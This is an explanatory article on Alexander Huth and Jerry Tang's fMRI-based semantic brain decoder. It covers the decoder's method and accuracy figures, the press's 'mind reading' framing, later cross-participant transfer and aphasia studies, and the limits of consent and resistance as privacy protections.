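# Alexander Huth's brain decoder in the press: the "mind reading" label and the decoder's limits

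## What did the 2023 decoder do, and how accurate was it?

The semantic decoder is a computer system that turns recordings of a person's brain activity into continuous text. Jerry Tang, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, and Alexander Huth, an assistant professor of neuroscience and computer science there, published it with two colleagues in *Nature Neuroscience* on 1 May 2023. The text follows the meaning of a story the person hears or silently tells, but mostly gets the exact words wrong. Much of the press called this mind reading.

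The team hoped that such a system might one day help people who are conscious but unable to speak, for example after a stroke, according to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People’s Minds* (2023). Other groups were already working on that problem with electrodes that surgeons place on the brain. The Texas method needs no surgery, but it is slower and less accurate than one such implant system in San Francisco, according to Michigan Public's NPR report *A decoder that uses brain scans to know what you mean — mostly* (2023). Earlier non-surgical systems had mostly managed single words or short phrases.

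### Why speech is hard to recover from a brain scan

The decoder works from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the flow of oxygen-rich blood to brain cells that have become more active. The scan is therefore an indirect and slow record of brain activity. The philosopher Stephen Rainey quotes the study's figures in *Rights and Wrongs in Talk of Mind-Reading Technology* (2024). A burst of neural activity makes the blood signal rise and fall over about 10 seconds, while English speakers say more than two words a second, so one image can carry traces of over 20 words. The decoder therefore has to produce many more words than it has images, which mathematicians call an ill-posed inverse problem. Many different sentences would produce nearly the same scan, so the scan alone cannot show which one the person heard.

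Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* compares the result to a long-exposure photograph of a busy city sidewalk, in which the faces blur. Huth says in The Language Neuroscience Podcast's *Encoding and decoding semantic representations with Alexander Huth* that the words are "all mashed up" but the ideas behind them change more slowly. An idea develops over a few seconds, which is slow enough for fMRI to detect. The decoder's paraphrasing is therefore more or less a result of fMRI's slowness. Electrical and magnetic recordings from outside the head (EEG and MEG) track brain activity much faster, but they have not solved the problem. d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, used both to decode single words and still described non-invasive language decoding as an open challenge.

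### How the decoder works

Three people each lay in the scanner for 16 hours, spread over 15 sessions, and listened to stories, mostly from *The Moth Radio Hour* and the *New York Times* podcast *Modern Love*. (Rainey gives seven participants, but the press reports and the US National Institutes of Health, which helped fund the work, give three.) Huth was one of the participants, according to The Columbian. The recordings took so many hours because a model of meaning has to be trained on a wide range of ideas. English has only about 40 speech sounds, Huth explained on a podcast, but people can express far more ideas than that.

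The team used each person's recordings to build an encoding model, which predicts how that person's brain will respond to any string of words. A model that goes straight from scan to language works badly. Huth said such a model predicts several features of the language at once without accounting for how those features vary together. The team therefore used the encoding model to check guesses about the words. Researchers in Jack Gallant's laboratory at Berkeley, where Huth trained, had developed this approach earlier to reconstruct video from brain scans.

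The guesses come from GPT-1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2018. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Tang and colleagues further trained GPT-1 on more than 200 million words of Reddit comments and on 240 stories from *The Moth* and *Modern Love* that they did not use to train or test the decoder. The encoding model also uses GPT-1 to represent what words mean in context.

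When a participant listens to a new story, the program repeats one cycle:

1. GPT-1 takes the text so far and proposes likely continuations.
2. The encoding model predicts the brain response that each continuation would cause in this person.
3. The program compares each prediction with the real scan and scores the match.
4. It keeps the best-scoring candidates, discards the others and starts again from step 1.

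Huth said the decoder keeps 20 to 100 candidates at any time, a method called beam search. This helps because evidence about a word keeps arriving for several seconds after the person hears it, so a candidate that ranked lower at first can later become the best one. A program that kept only its best guess at each step could not go back and correct a mistake.

Huth describes the method as Bayesian, after the rule for combining evidence with prior expectations:

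P(words | scan) ∝ P(scan | words) × P(words)

The left side is the probability of some words given the scan, which is what the researchers want. On the right, the encoding model supplies the first term (how well the words would explain the scan) and GPT-1 supplies the second (how plausible the words are as English). The true words appear nowhere in the formula. MIT Technology Review's *Brain scans can translate a person’s thoughts into words* (2023) mistakenly describes the decoder as checking its guesses against "the actual words", when the program only compares predicted brain responses with recorded ones.

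The output's smooth grammar is therefore largely due to GPT-1. Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist in Paris who took no part in the study, told the magazine that an AI model "makes up sentences from vague information" about the general topic. That description of the mechanism is roughly accurate, but measurements are needed to determine how vague the information is.

### One sentence in detail

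Scientific American printed a passage that a study participant heard and the passage that the decoder produced from the scan. The two appear below in pieces, matched by meaning.

| Heard | Decoded | Survived | Lost | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I got up from the air mattress" | "i just continued to walk up to the window" | A narrator on the move | The air mattress, getting up | Walking |
| "and pressed my face against the glass of the bedroom window" | "and open the glass i stood on my toes and peered out" | The window, the glass, looking out | The bedroom, the face against the pane | Opening the window, standing on tiptoe |
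| "expecting to see eyes staring back at me" | "i didn’t see anything" | The act of seeing | The eyes, the expectation | |
| "but instead finding only darkness" | "and looked up again i saw nothing" | Finding nothing there | The darkness | A second look |

The decoded version keeps the basic events, in which someone goes to a window, looks out and sees nothing. But no reader could tell from it that the person in the original goes to the window out of fear that somebody is outside. The invented details are also hard to spot. A person at a window might stand on tiptoe, and nothing in the text separates that detail from the parts based on the scan.

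A second pair, read on the podcast, shows the decoder's best-known weakness, which is confusing who did what. The participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet" and, just after, "I just jumped out right when I needed to." The decoder returned "She has not even started to learn to drive yet," followed by "I had to push her out of the car." The decoded version keeps the ideas of cars, driving and a sudden exit, but the speaker becomes "she", and the person who jumped is instead pushed by someone else. "It doesn't know who is doing what to whom," Huth said at a briefing covered in Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people’s thoughts using brain scans*. The researchers do not know why the decoder has so much trouble with pronouns. Scientific American reports that it cannot recover the names of people or places at all.

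The team selected these sample segments by hand to show the decoder's typical behavior, according to a UT Austin picture caption. They show what kinds of errors the decoder makes, but the numbers are needed to tell how often it makes them.

### Four figures for accuracy

The four figures commonly given for the decoder's accuracy measure different things, so they can all be true even though they seem to conflict. The decoder gets more than 90 percent of words wrong, matches the meaning about half the time, beats chance at 72 to 82 percent of points in a story, and lets readers of its output answer nine of 16 questions.

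The harshest measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words that must be replaced, deleted or inserted to turn the output into the original, divided by the number of words in the original. Matuschak gives a rate of 92 to 94 percent in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, a set of reading notes named after the study, and calls the measure misleading for a system that aims at the gist. For example, the original driver's license sentence has seven words and the decoded version ten, and the only word they share in the right place is "yet". Fixing the rest takes nine corrections, for an error rate of 129 percent, although the two sentences are clearly related. Still, the output is close to useless as a transcript, and Huth himself called the error rate "god awful" on the podcast.

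The figure of about half comes from UT Austin, which says the text "closely (and sometimes precisely)" matches the intended meaning about half the time. Huth said more loosely in *I Know What You're Thinking*, an episode of the university's podcast Point of Discovery, that the output is "pretty good" half the time and "goes off the rails" the other half. That sounds like an estimate from someone who has read a lot of decoder output, and it is probably best to treat it as one. It is still useful because it is the only one of the four figures that comes with a plain description of the bad half.

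Scientific American's figure of 72 to 82 percent is the share of time points in the stories at which the decoded text was closer in meaning to the original than would be expected by chance. It is the easiest figure to misread, because it looks like the decoder's accuracy. Any two passages of English storytelling have something in common, so even text unrelated to the scan would score above zero. Scoring above the chance level shows that the scan contributed real information about the story, but not that the result is correct or that a reader would recognize the sentence. "She has not even started to learn to drive yet" would very likely pass, and a sentence about parking or a bus might too. Huth described a similar gap when a decoder was run on a person other than the one it was built for. He said the signal was statistically detectable, but "qualitatively, it's garbage". At the remaining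 18 to 28 percent of time points, the output did not meet even this low standard.

For the last figure, the team asked people who had seen only the decoded words to answer 16 reading comprehension questions about the original story. They could answer nine, or 56 percent, according to the passage of the study that Rainey quotes. This test comes closest to what most people would mean by getting the gist, because errors count only if they mislead a reader. Someone reading the decoded driver's license passage could say that it involves a person who cannot drive, but would be wrong about who that person is. The score is close to Huth's "half the time", but he was referring to stretches of text, not questions, and the match may be partly luck. With 16 questions, one or two answers either way would change the score noticeably.

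Rainey raises a doubt that applies to all of these numbers except perhaps the word error rate. GPT-1 had been trained on other episodes of the same shows, and such shows have a house style, so the model could more easily sound like the right kind of story. This is a fair point about the tone of the output, but it does less to explain why the text follows one particular story and not another from the same show, since the program could only get that information from the scan.

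The more basic limit is that the study had only three participants. A scientist noted this in a comment that the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, sent to journalists, and added that the output was not always accurate even after 16 hours of recordings from each participant. Judging by a photo caption in NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), the participants were also members of the laboratory. Brain-imaging researchers are presumably better than most people at lying still and paying attention, so the accuracy figures may well be near the best the 2023 system could do.

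### Imagined stories and silent films

The team also asked participants to tell a one-minute story silently in their heads, and ran the same decoders without retraining them on imagined speech. Scientific American reports that the results were weaker than for heard stories but still better than chance. According to the NIH summary, there were five possible stories, and the researchers could tell from the output which one the person was imagining. Picking one story out of five is much easier than transcribing it, because a few correct ideas are enough to identify the story and blind guessing would be right a fifth of the time.

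In another test, the participants watched four short films without dialogue, including Pixar shorts, and were not asked to put the action into words. According to UT Austin, the decoder's text accurately described "certain events" in the films. Accuracy was again lower than for speech, and in its summary the NIH reported only general descriptions.

Huth found the films more surprising than the imagined stories. At the press briefing he said, "I think we are decoding something that is deeper than language," and to Science News he described the target as "the idea of the thing". He described the ordinary output more modestly, as "kind of a 'gist,'" or a paraphrase. The films support part of the larger claim, because a decoder that depended on the sound of speech would have had nothing to decode. Results from separate parts of the brain also support it. By most measures the decoder beat chance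 using only one of three brain regions, according to the NIH, and data from either of two of those regions was enough to reproduce most of the word sequences decoded from the whole brain. Information about meaning seems to be spread widely, with considerable overlap.

It is harder to say whether the decoder detects something deeper than language. People can narrate a film to themselves unprompted, and the decoder would presumably pick up some of that narration, as it did with the imagined stories. GPT-1 also produces only words, so the output would be sentences whatever the brain was doing.

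## How did newspapers and magazines come to call it mind reading?

The phrase "mind reading" came mainly from headline writers and publicists. In May 2023 the New York Times, the Guardian and CNN put it in headlines about the decoder, and a press site for journalists used it too. The reporters were usually more careful, and the scientists they quoted rarely used the phrase except to reject it. Journalists had already been applying the label to brain scans for more than a decade.

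### The Times, the Guardian and Scientific American

*A.I. Is Getting Better at Mind-Reading* (Whang, 2023), published in the Times, opens by asking readers to think of a tasteless joke they kept to themselves at dinner, and then to imagine that someone could listen in. The next paragraph describes an AI that could "translate the private thoughts of human subjects". The study did not test anything like the joke, because the researchers set every task. The imagined stories came closest to private thought, but participants repeated them aloud afterward so that the team could check the decoder's output.

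Whang gives readers two pairs of original and decoded text, the window passage and one from the imagined stories, but no accuracy figure. In the second pair, the participant imagined looking for a message from a wife who had changed her mind and was coming back. The decoder returned "I thought she would come to me and say she misses me." This keeps the hoped-for reunion but loses the message and the change of mind. It illustrates well what Huth means by gist, though two examples can't show how often the decoder does this well. Whang also makes a small mistake in writing that the decoder turned imagined speech "into actual speech", since it produces only text.

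Whang explains in the last two paragraphs that the decoder needs long training for each person, that one built for one person failed on another, and that participants could disrupt it by thinking about other things. Whang ends by writing that AI will for now have to read minds one at a time, "and with our permission". That is a fair summary of the 2023 results, but anyone who stopped halfway would have missed it. The sentence also narrows the headline but keeps its main idea, that the decoder reads minds.

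Hannah Devlin's report in the Guardian, headlined *AI makes non-invasive mind-reading possible by turning thoughts into text*, went further, saying that the decoder allowed thoughts to be read non-invasively "for the first time" and with "uncanny accuracy". The claim that it was the first is hard to defend. Scientific American mentions a 2010 study in which scientists used fMRI to put yes-or-no questions to a man who could not control his body and seemed to be unconscious. A silent answer to a question is surely a thought, and those scientists read it without surgery. The advance in 2023 was decoding continuous language. MIT Technology Review made only that narrower claim, reporting that, according to the researchers, nobody had produced whole sentences from fMRI recordings before.

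"Uncanny accuracy" also fits badly with the Guardian report's later statement that the text matched the intended meaning about half the time. That statement closely follows one in UT Austin's press release, and the report and the release also share quotations and examples. Reporters often borrow from press releases, and here the borrowing gave Guardian readers an accuracy figure that the Times report left out.

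In Scientific American, Allison Parshall leaves open whether a scanner combined with a language model reads minds, although the report looks like the exception among the three. Parshall writes near the top that fMRI "isn't a mind-reading tool", but this refers to the scanner on its own, because neuroscientists cannot look at a brain scan and know what the person was seeing, hearing or thinking. In the next paragraph, Parshall describes scientists "pushing against that fundamental barrier", and the decoder is the main example of their progress. The headline includes the phrase "a Glimpse into Your Thoughts".

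The magazine's editors were less cautious when they later reprinted the article in a special edition under the title "AI Mind Reader". The magazine's website gives no date for that issue, but digits in the article's DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, point to September 2025. The text has also changed since 2023, as it now mentions GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024.

Whang quoted two scientists from outside the Texas team, Shinji Nishimoto of Osaka University and Greta Tuckute of MIT, and Parshall quoted two others, Anna Ivanova of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Martin Schrimpf of EPFL in Switzerland. All four spoke well of the work, and none of them used the words "mind reading" in the quotations. Neither article included a real skeptic, but MIT Technology Review quoted Romain Brette, who doubted that the decoder was approaching "thought-reading level".

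### How soon readers learned that the decoder needs cooperation

Mind reading frightens many people mainly because someone could do it to them without their consent, so it matters how early an article mentions that the decoder works only on a willing person.

CNN's reporter, O'Sullivan, learned in the scanner that the decoder also requires individual training. In *How the technology behind ChatGPT could make mind-reading a reality*, O'Sullivan recounts that the researchers played part of a *Wizard of Oz* audiobook about Dorothy on the yellow brick road. O'Sullivan spent less than half an hour in the machine, and the decoder could not recover the passage. Huth then listened to the same audio, and a decoder trained on Huth's own brain got parts of it right. This is probably the clearest demonstration in any of the coverage that the system has to learn each brain separately. The article ran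 under a mind-reading headline, although Huth tells O'Sullivan in it that the team does not like the term. CNN's editors used a different label for the accompanying video, which they titled *Neuroscientists test out brain-reading AI on CNN reporter*.

NPR, by contrast, said in a report that WNYC also carried that the technology "can't read minds" because it works only when a participant is actively cooperating. The table compares these two American reports with four others.

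| Report | Wording of the headline | First mention that the person must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Science News | "decoded people’s thoughts" | The line under the headline |
| NPR, carried by WNYC | "to know what you mean — mostly" | Fourth paragraph |
| CNN (O’Sullivan) | "could make mind-reading a reality" | Well past the middle |
| MIT Technology Review | "translate a person’s thoughts into words" | Third paragraph from the end |
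| Scientific American | "a Glimpse into Your Thoughts" | Next-to-last paragraph |
| New York Times (Whang) | "Getting Better at Mind-Reading" | Last paragraph |

The headline is a poor guide to how an article treats the decoder's limits. In Scientific American, Parshall mentioned early on that the decoder needs extensive training for each user, but mentioned that a person could resist it almost as late in the article as the Times did. Science News compared the scan to Dumbledore's wand and called the result a "mind-reading" feat, in quotation marks. Yet its first sentence ends with the condition that the person cooperates, and it was also the outlet that printed the decoder's word error rate.

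That choice of figure must have affected what readers thought the decoder could do. Science News reported that it got nearly every word wrong, the Guardian reported that it matched the meaning about half the time, and Scientific American gave the much higher figure for how often it beat chance. Even if all three reports were accurate, careful readers could come away with very different ideas of the decoder.

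### How the wording spread

Popular science sites described the decoder as reading thoughts before the study appeared in a journal. Tang, Huth and colleagues posted a preprint on bioRxiv on 29 September 2022, and The Scientist, a magazine for life scientists, covered it in van Deelen's *Researchers Report Decoding Thoughts from fMRI Data*. "Decoding thoughts" is close to the researchers' own wording, but two popular science sites that drew on van Deelen's report used "read" instead. Live Science put the verb in quotation marks in its headline, *Scientists design algorithm that 'reads' people's thoughts from brain scans*. The web address of IFLScience's article contains the words "new brain scanning algorithm can read your thoughts", without quotation marks around the verb. Yirka (2022) covered the same preprint but used "reconstruct" in the title, *Decoder uses fMRI brain scans to reconstruct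 human thoughts*.

All these headlines call what the decoder picks up "thoughts", although its best results came from stories that people were listening to. The substitution is easy to make because a person following a story is thinking about it. But a reader who sees "thoughts" probably pictures something that starts in the person's own head, which was true only of the imagined stories.

Some coverage in 2023 also wrongly described the Texas system as turning thoughts into text in real time. The news agency AFP correctly reported that the team still hoped to achieve this. The writer at Live Science had explained in 2022 that fMRI cannot capture brain activity in real time. The error makes the decoder sound like a listening device, but the researchers recorded the scans first and decoded them afterward.

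When the journal published the study, reporters could also find the label in material written for them. Scimex, a science news portal for journalists, carried a summary titled *Mind-reading device can tell the story you're imagining*, which describes the decoder as "essentially a mind-reading device". Directly below it is the press release from Springer Nature, the journal's publisher, which is titled "Language decoder can reconstruct meaning from brain scans" and never uses the phrase. A note on the portal refers to the end of an embargo, the period in which journalists can read about a study but not yet report it, so some reporters could probably see the label before any of them had published a word. There is no evidence that the Times or the Guardian took it from there, and an editor could easily think of "mind reading" independently.

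UT Austin's role is more mixed. Its main press release was headlined "Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People’s Minds" and did not call this mind reading. But the release blurred hearing and thinking when it described the participant who heard the driver's license sentence through headphones as having "their thoughts translated". The university also added a line that directed readers to the Times article and gave its mind-reading headline in full. Medical Xpress (2023) carried a fuller version of the release, including a question-and-answer section that ruled out secret use.

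Other parts of the university went further. *Brain Decoder*, in the university's science magazine, Texas Scientist, listed "a type of mind reading" among the year's advances in artificial intelligence. The university's machine learning site promoted the CNN story under CNN's headline, with the claim that the laboratory's system "can read minds". Huth had turned down that description in the interview, and O'Sullivan had claimed less, writing that AI cannot easily read our minds yet. *UT Researchers Use AI to Translate Thoughts Into Text* (2023), in the alumni magazine, Alcalde, was more restrained and reported Huth's view that there was no reason to worry about "robot mind-reading just yet". It would therefore be unfair to say that the press forced the label on a reluctant university.

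Commentary by academics, some of it calm and some alarmed, spread the label further. A day after publication, the neuroscientist Christina Maher explained the study under a headline that began "Mind reading?" Maher (2023) was one of the sources for The Week's *Neurotechnology*, a round-up whose full headline is a question about how "new mind-reading technology" works. Its writer took from Maher the line that the technology to decode thoughts is "drawing ever closer" and the reassurance that "we don’t need to worry just yet". The article included this reassurance, but its headline presupposed that mind-reading technology exists.

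The most alarmed piece was an essay in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, whose headline called the implications "terrifying". The essay acknowledges that participants had to cooperate in both training and using the decoder. But it quotes the researchers' warning that future decoders might get around those requirements, and concludes that mind-reading technology could one day be used on people against their will. It then describes bosses, teachers and state officials invading private thoughts, and ends with Winston Smith, the hero of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, being arrested and executed for one unspoken sentence.

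The study did not come close to decoding a single silent sentence from an unwilling person. Still, Tang and Huth had themselves raised the possibility that the essay took as its premise, because they wanted lawmakers to act early. Their warning about the future was easy to turn into a frightening headline about the present.

Editors could have used plainer wording than "mind reading". Smithsonian Magazine wrote about using AI to "decode words from brain scans", and NIH described a "brain decoder" that turns brain activity into words. Both phrases are accurate and short enough for a headline.

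### An older label that is still in use

Journalists were already writing about mind reading in 2011, when Gallant's laboratory published its video reconstructions. In December of the following year, Salon (2012) imagined lovers checking whether their partners truly cared for them, in a section titled "Practical telepathy", but also warned that the startling claims about decoding were "strictly limited" at the time. Five years later, the essay *Brain scanners allow scientists to ‘read minds’* (2017) asked whether the technology could lead to a "Big Brother" future. Much of the reaction to the Texas decoder, including the references to Orwell, had already appeared six years before the decoder was published.

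The label covered very different machines. The World Economic Forum's *This mind-reading AI can see what you're thinking* (2018) was about Japanese researchers who reconstructed pictures from the brain activity of people looking at them. Their program could also handle artificial shapes that were not in its training data, which was a real advance. But the people in the scanner were mostly looking at something, despite the word "thinking" in the headline. Other universities besides Texas used the label too. Purdue University publicized a decoder for video as "a sort of mind-reading technology", and a Princeton blog titled a post *Reading Minds (Almost)*.

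Scientific American has been inconsistent about describing brain decoding as mind reading. Its article *AI Can Re-create What You See from a Brain Scan* covered an image decoder that researchers had posted as a preprint in December 2022. The article said that "mind reading" overstates what such technology can do, and quoted Shailee Jain, one of the Texas study's four authors, who said, "I don’t think we’re mind reading." In November 2025 the magazine carried *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity*, a news article from *Nature* about a system that writes captions for what people see or picture. It opens by saying that reading a person's mind is "now one step closer to reality". Different writers and editors produced these pieces, so the change may not reflect a decision by anyone.

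The newest round of headlines came in the fall of 2026. Michal Irani's group at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel had built Brain-IT, a system that recreates the picture a person is looking at. The researchers trained it on a public set of scans from eight people who had viewed thousands of images. In September, the Jewish Chronicle called it an *AI system that can ‘read your mind’*. On 1 October, MIT Technology Review called it an AI "mind-reading" tool in a headline, and according to *Media Monitor* (2026) it used the same phrase in the title of that day's newsletter. The magazine had not used the phrase for the Texas decoder three years earlier. Its Brain-IT headline put the phrase in quotation marks and correctly described the tool as reconstructing what a person is looking at.

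A few days later, Landymore (2026) dropped that distinction in *New AI Can Figure Out What You're Thinking About*, published on the technology site Futurism. Landymore writes in one sentence that the tool can predict "what you’re looking at" and that it recreates "what you’re picturing", then says it is "barely an exaggeration" to call this mind reading. The people whose scans trained the system were looking at pictures, not imagining them.

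## Does it still need long training and a willing person?

The decoder still works only on people who cooperate, but it no longer needs 16 hours of recordings from each person. By 2025 Huth and Tang could adapt a decoder trained on other people to a new person with about an hour of scanning, though it was considerably less accurate. In 2023 they had relied on the need for cooperation and long training when reporters asked whether the decoder threatened anyone's privacy.

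Huth had a separate objection to the phrase "mind reading". He told the podcast Unexplainable that the lab generally avoids it because it is vague, though he was not saying that it is false. The podcast's reporter added that Huth prefers "decoding". Whether people should worry about the decoder depends more on what it needs from the person in the scanner than on what it is called.

### Training time

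The team told MIT Technology Review that its 2023 recordings were over five times larger than the data sets typical of fMRI language studies. The recordings also had to come from the person whose brain the team wanted to decode, because the exact layout of the brain's specialized regions varies from person to person.

Two scientists quoted in Scientific American disagreed about whether this would change. Martin Schrimpf, the EPFL neuroscientist, said the technology is "not like earbuds", which work for anyone who puts them in, but he guessed that it would need less customization as researchers learned what people's brains have in common. Huth expected the opposite because he thought more accurate models would be more detailed and so need an even more precise fit to each person.

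Huth's own laboratory then produced some of the best evidence for Schrimpf's guess. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, described a way to transfer a decoder from one person to another, and they published a study of the method in the journal *Current Biology* in February 2025. It works because people's brains contain much the same specialized regions, even if the regions sit in slightly different places. The procedure has four steps:

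1. The researchers build decoders the long way for a few reference participants, who each listen to 10 hours of stories.
2. The new person and the reference participants all watch the same silent films, or hear the same stories, for 70 minutes.
3. A program called a converter compares these recordings and learns to predict the activity in a reference participant's brain from the activity in the new person's brain.
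4. When the new person hears an unfamiliar story, the converter changes the scan into the activity expected from a reference brain, and the reference decoder turns that into text.

The converter only has to learn which parts of the two brains respond alike, and a film scene without dialogue can show that as well as a spoken sentence can. It doesn't have to learn anything about words, because the decoder has already been through the slow process of learning how the brain represents thousands of ideas, using another person's brain recordings.

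Tang and Huth tested this in 2024 on three people. Each took a turn as the new person while the other two served as references. The table gives the results for a story the researchers left out of training.

| Decoder | Recordings from the new person | Score (standard deviations above chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Built on the person's own scans | 10 hours of stories | 15.3 |
| Transferred from other people | 70 minutes of stories | 9.2 |
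| Transferred from other people | 70 minutes of silent films | 8.3 |

The score measures how closely the meanings match, not what percentage of the story was recovered. The transferred decoders kept about 60 percent of the full decoder's margin over chance when the new person had heard stories, and about 54 percent when the person had only watched films. They also beat decoders built from the same small amount of the new person's own data, so a transferred decoder is the better choice for somebody who can spare only an hour.

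Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* described the loss as smaller, reporting that the predictions were "slightly more accurate" for the original participants. Unless the results improved a lot between the 2024 paper and the 2025 one, "slightly" is too generous. The report's sample passage gives a better idea of the quality. A speaker in the story says "I'm a waitress at an ice cream parlor", then says she doesn't know where she wants to be, only that it isn't there. A decoder transferred with film data returned "I was at a job I thought was boring", followed by a remark about having to take orders. This output keeps the unhappy job and perhaps the waitressing, but omits the ice cream parlor and the uncertainty about the future.

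This evidence clearly favors Schrimpf on scanning time, but it favors Huth on accuracy because ten hours of a person's own data still gave by far the best decoder. Other studies are split in a similar way. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants*, a 2025 study of eight people with 13.5 hours of recordings each, found that collecting more data from each person improved decoding more than combining data from several people. Its conclusion applies only to data sets of about that size, and its decoder worked differently from the Texas one.

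Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, found more support for Schrimpf. This time they transferred only the encoding model, the part that predicts brain responses from words, among four healthy people. The calculation is a multiplication of two sets of weights:

new person's model = β × γ

Here β predicts how the reference participants' brains respond to given words, and γ predicts the new person's brain activity from theirs. With short recordings, these models predicted responses better than models built from the new person's data alone, and they improved as the researchers added reference participants. The study used at most three reference participants, so it is hard to say how far the improvement would continue with many more. The study also evaluated brain maps and response predictions, not decoded text.

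### People with aphasia

The shorter training matters most for people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. Huth told The Daily Texan (*UT researchers develop AI brain decoder with promising uses for aphasia patients*, 2025) that the original decoder would require them to sit through more than a dozen scanning sessions and understand the podcasts, which some of them cannot do. Using silent films instead removes the need to understand podcasts and most of the scanning time.

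When the *Current Biology* study appeared, researchers had not yet tested the method on a real patient. According to the UT Austin press release *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025), the participants were neurologically healthy, and the researchers ran analyses that imitated the brain damage found in aphasia. The decoder could still recover the story. But because this kind of simulation can only remove information from a healthy brain's recording, it cannot show how a brain reorganizes itself after years of living with an injury.

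Seven months later the group presented *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke* (Tang, Millanski and colleagues, 2025), a study of two people. One had mild to moderate aphasia, mainly affecting speech production, and the other had severe difficulty in both speaking and understanding. Both were scanned while they watched an hour of silent films and listened to three hours of stories. The researchers then transferred decoders to them from three healthy people and report that these recovered the gist of new films and stories. The organization of meaning in the undamaged parts of their brains was also consistent with that in the healthy participants.

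This is encouraging, although the conference abstract gives no accuracy figure and covers only two people. Four hours of recordings is also more than the single hour in the headlines, and because the team used both films and stories, the test does not show that films alone would be enough for a patient. More importantly, the decoder recovered what these people were watching and hearing, but they need help expressing what they want to say. Huth told Live Science that one of the team's next steps was to build an interface for that purpose.

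### Cooperation during training

In 2023, Huth and Tang claimed that nobody could build a working decoder for a person who had not cooperated in the training. They also claimed that a person who had cooperated could still block the decoder later.

To test the claim about training, the team trained decoders on one participant's scans and tested them on another's. The researchers told MIT Technology Review that these decoders performed "barely above chance". Huth was blunter in an interview with the radio program Texas Standard, telling Brisbin (2023) in *‘Science fiction into science fact’*, "That doesn't work at all, currently." In a question-and-answer section of its press release, UT Austin said without qualification that training could not be skipped.

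The Texas decoder still needs training with a willing person, but that requirement now protects people less than it did. The 2023 test used no training data from the person being decoded, and Huth called the output garbage. The transfer method adds about an hour of such data, and its output keeps much of a story's meaning. Training previously took 16 hours of listening.

Tang and Huth point out that the new procedure still requires a person's cooperation, but that using films for one step and stories for another can hide the connection between the data people give and what others can decode from that data. Somebody might cooperate with a vision study by watching Pixar shorts in a scanner, without knowing that this also gives a researcher what they need to decode language from later scans of that person. Tang and Huth conclude that people need to know what brain data can reveal, and that mental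 privacy needs new rights and regulations.

Research on decoding pictures has further reduced the need for individual training. *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) describes a system that decodes what people are looking at and works across people and scanners without retraining, even if those people have not seen the same images. The system still uses a model of how each new brain responds, presumably built from some scans of that person, and it does not decode language. But it makes it risky to assume that training time will not fall below an hour.

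### Resisting the decoder

Researchers also tested whether the decoder needs a willing person. Participants with a trained decoder listened to a story while either naming and imagining animals or silently telling themselves a different story. Both tasks "rendered it completely unusable," Huth said in Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)*, an article first published by Undark. According to Airhart, people can resist the improved 2025 decoder in the same way.

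Such simple tricks succeed partly because the decoder depends on attention as well as hearing. In *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, an early conference abstract on the decoder, Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2022) played participants a recording of several speakers and told them which one to follow. The decoder reconstructed the speech they were attending to. A person who is busy listing animals has little attention left for the story.

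Huth sometimes described this protection as stronger than the experiments showed. He told Brisbin that a person has to be "very deliberately, actively" thinking a sentence before the decoder can read it out. But the decoder worked, though less well, on people who were just watching silent films. The experiments support the weaker claim that the person has to pay attention to the material.

Huth said that when participants resisted the decoder by telling themselves a different story from the one in their headphones, the team could decode neither story. But the same decoder could pick up silently told stories when nothing was playing. The two stories probably interfered with each other in the scan. If so, telling another story may be a poor defense when nothing is playing, because the decoder could pick up that story.

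Participants in the tests were also protecting a story they had no need to hide, because the researchers had chosen it. An interrogator would want a person's own knowledge or plans, and a participant's success in blocking a podcast is only indirect evidence of whether someone could protect those.

In a question-and-answer section, UT Austin addressed whether an authoritarian regime could use the decoder on political prisoners without their knowledge. It said no, because the system needs "a willing subject" and large, expensive equipment. That is a good reason to doubt secret use, but a much weaker one to doubt use by force. The decoder needs a person who lies still and pays attention, and a frightened prisoner might do both without being willing in the ordinary sense. All the participants were volunteers who resisted because the researchers asked them to, and they faced no penalty for it.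 Nobody knows how long a person could keep resisting by naming animals under threat, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment to find out. An interrogator would also see that the output had turned to gibberish, and could punish the prisoner for it.

Huth and Tang did not claim that either protection would hold against later decoders. In a Medium article quoted by Scientific American, Tang wrote that what researchers can decode from a brain scan a year from now "may be very different from what ...". A person can resist the decoder by thinking about animals, for example, but only during the scan. The owner of the recording can run a better decoder on it years later.

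An inaccurate decoder could also do harm. Huth told Brisbin that the system is not accurate enough for law enforcement, but that police had used the polygraph despite its inaccuracy. The decoder's high error rate does not by itself protect anybody, because an investigator could find a smooth, confident-sounding sentence convincing even if its details were invented.

### The scanner

In 2023 the most effective practical barrier was probably the fMRI scanner, which fills a room, costs millions of dollars, and cannot be used on people without their noticing. Tang told BBC Science Focus, in *Your brain may not be private for much longer. Here’s why*, that portable, high-resolution methods were a key step toward more practical systems. The researchers therefore hope to remove the same barrier they cited as a protection. The aim is benign, since patients cannot use a hospital scanner to hold conversations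 at home.

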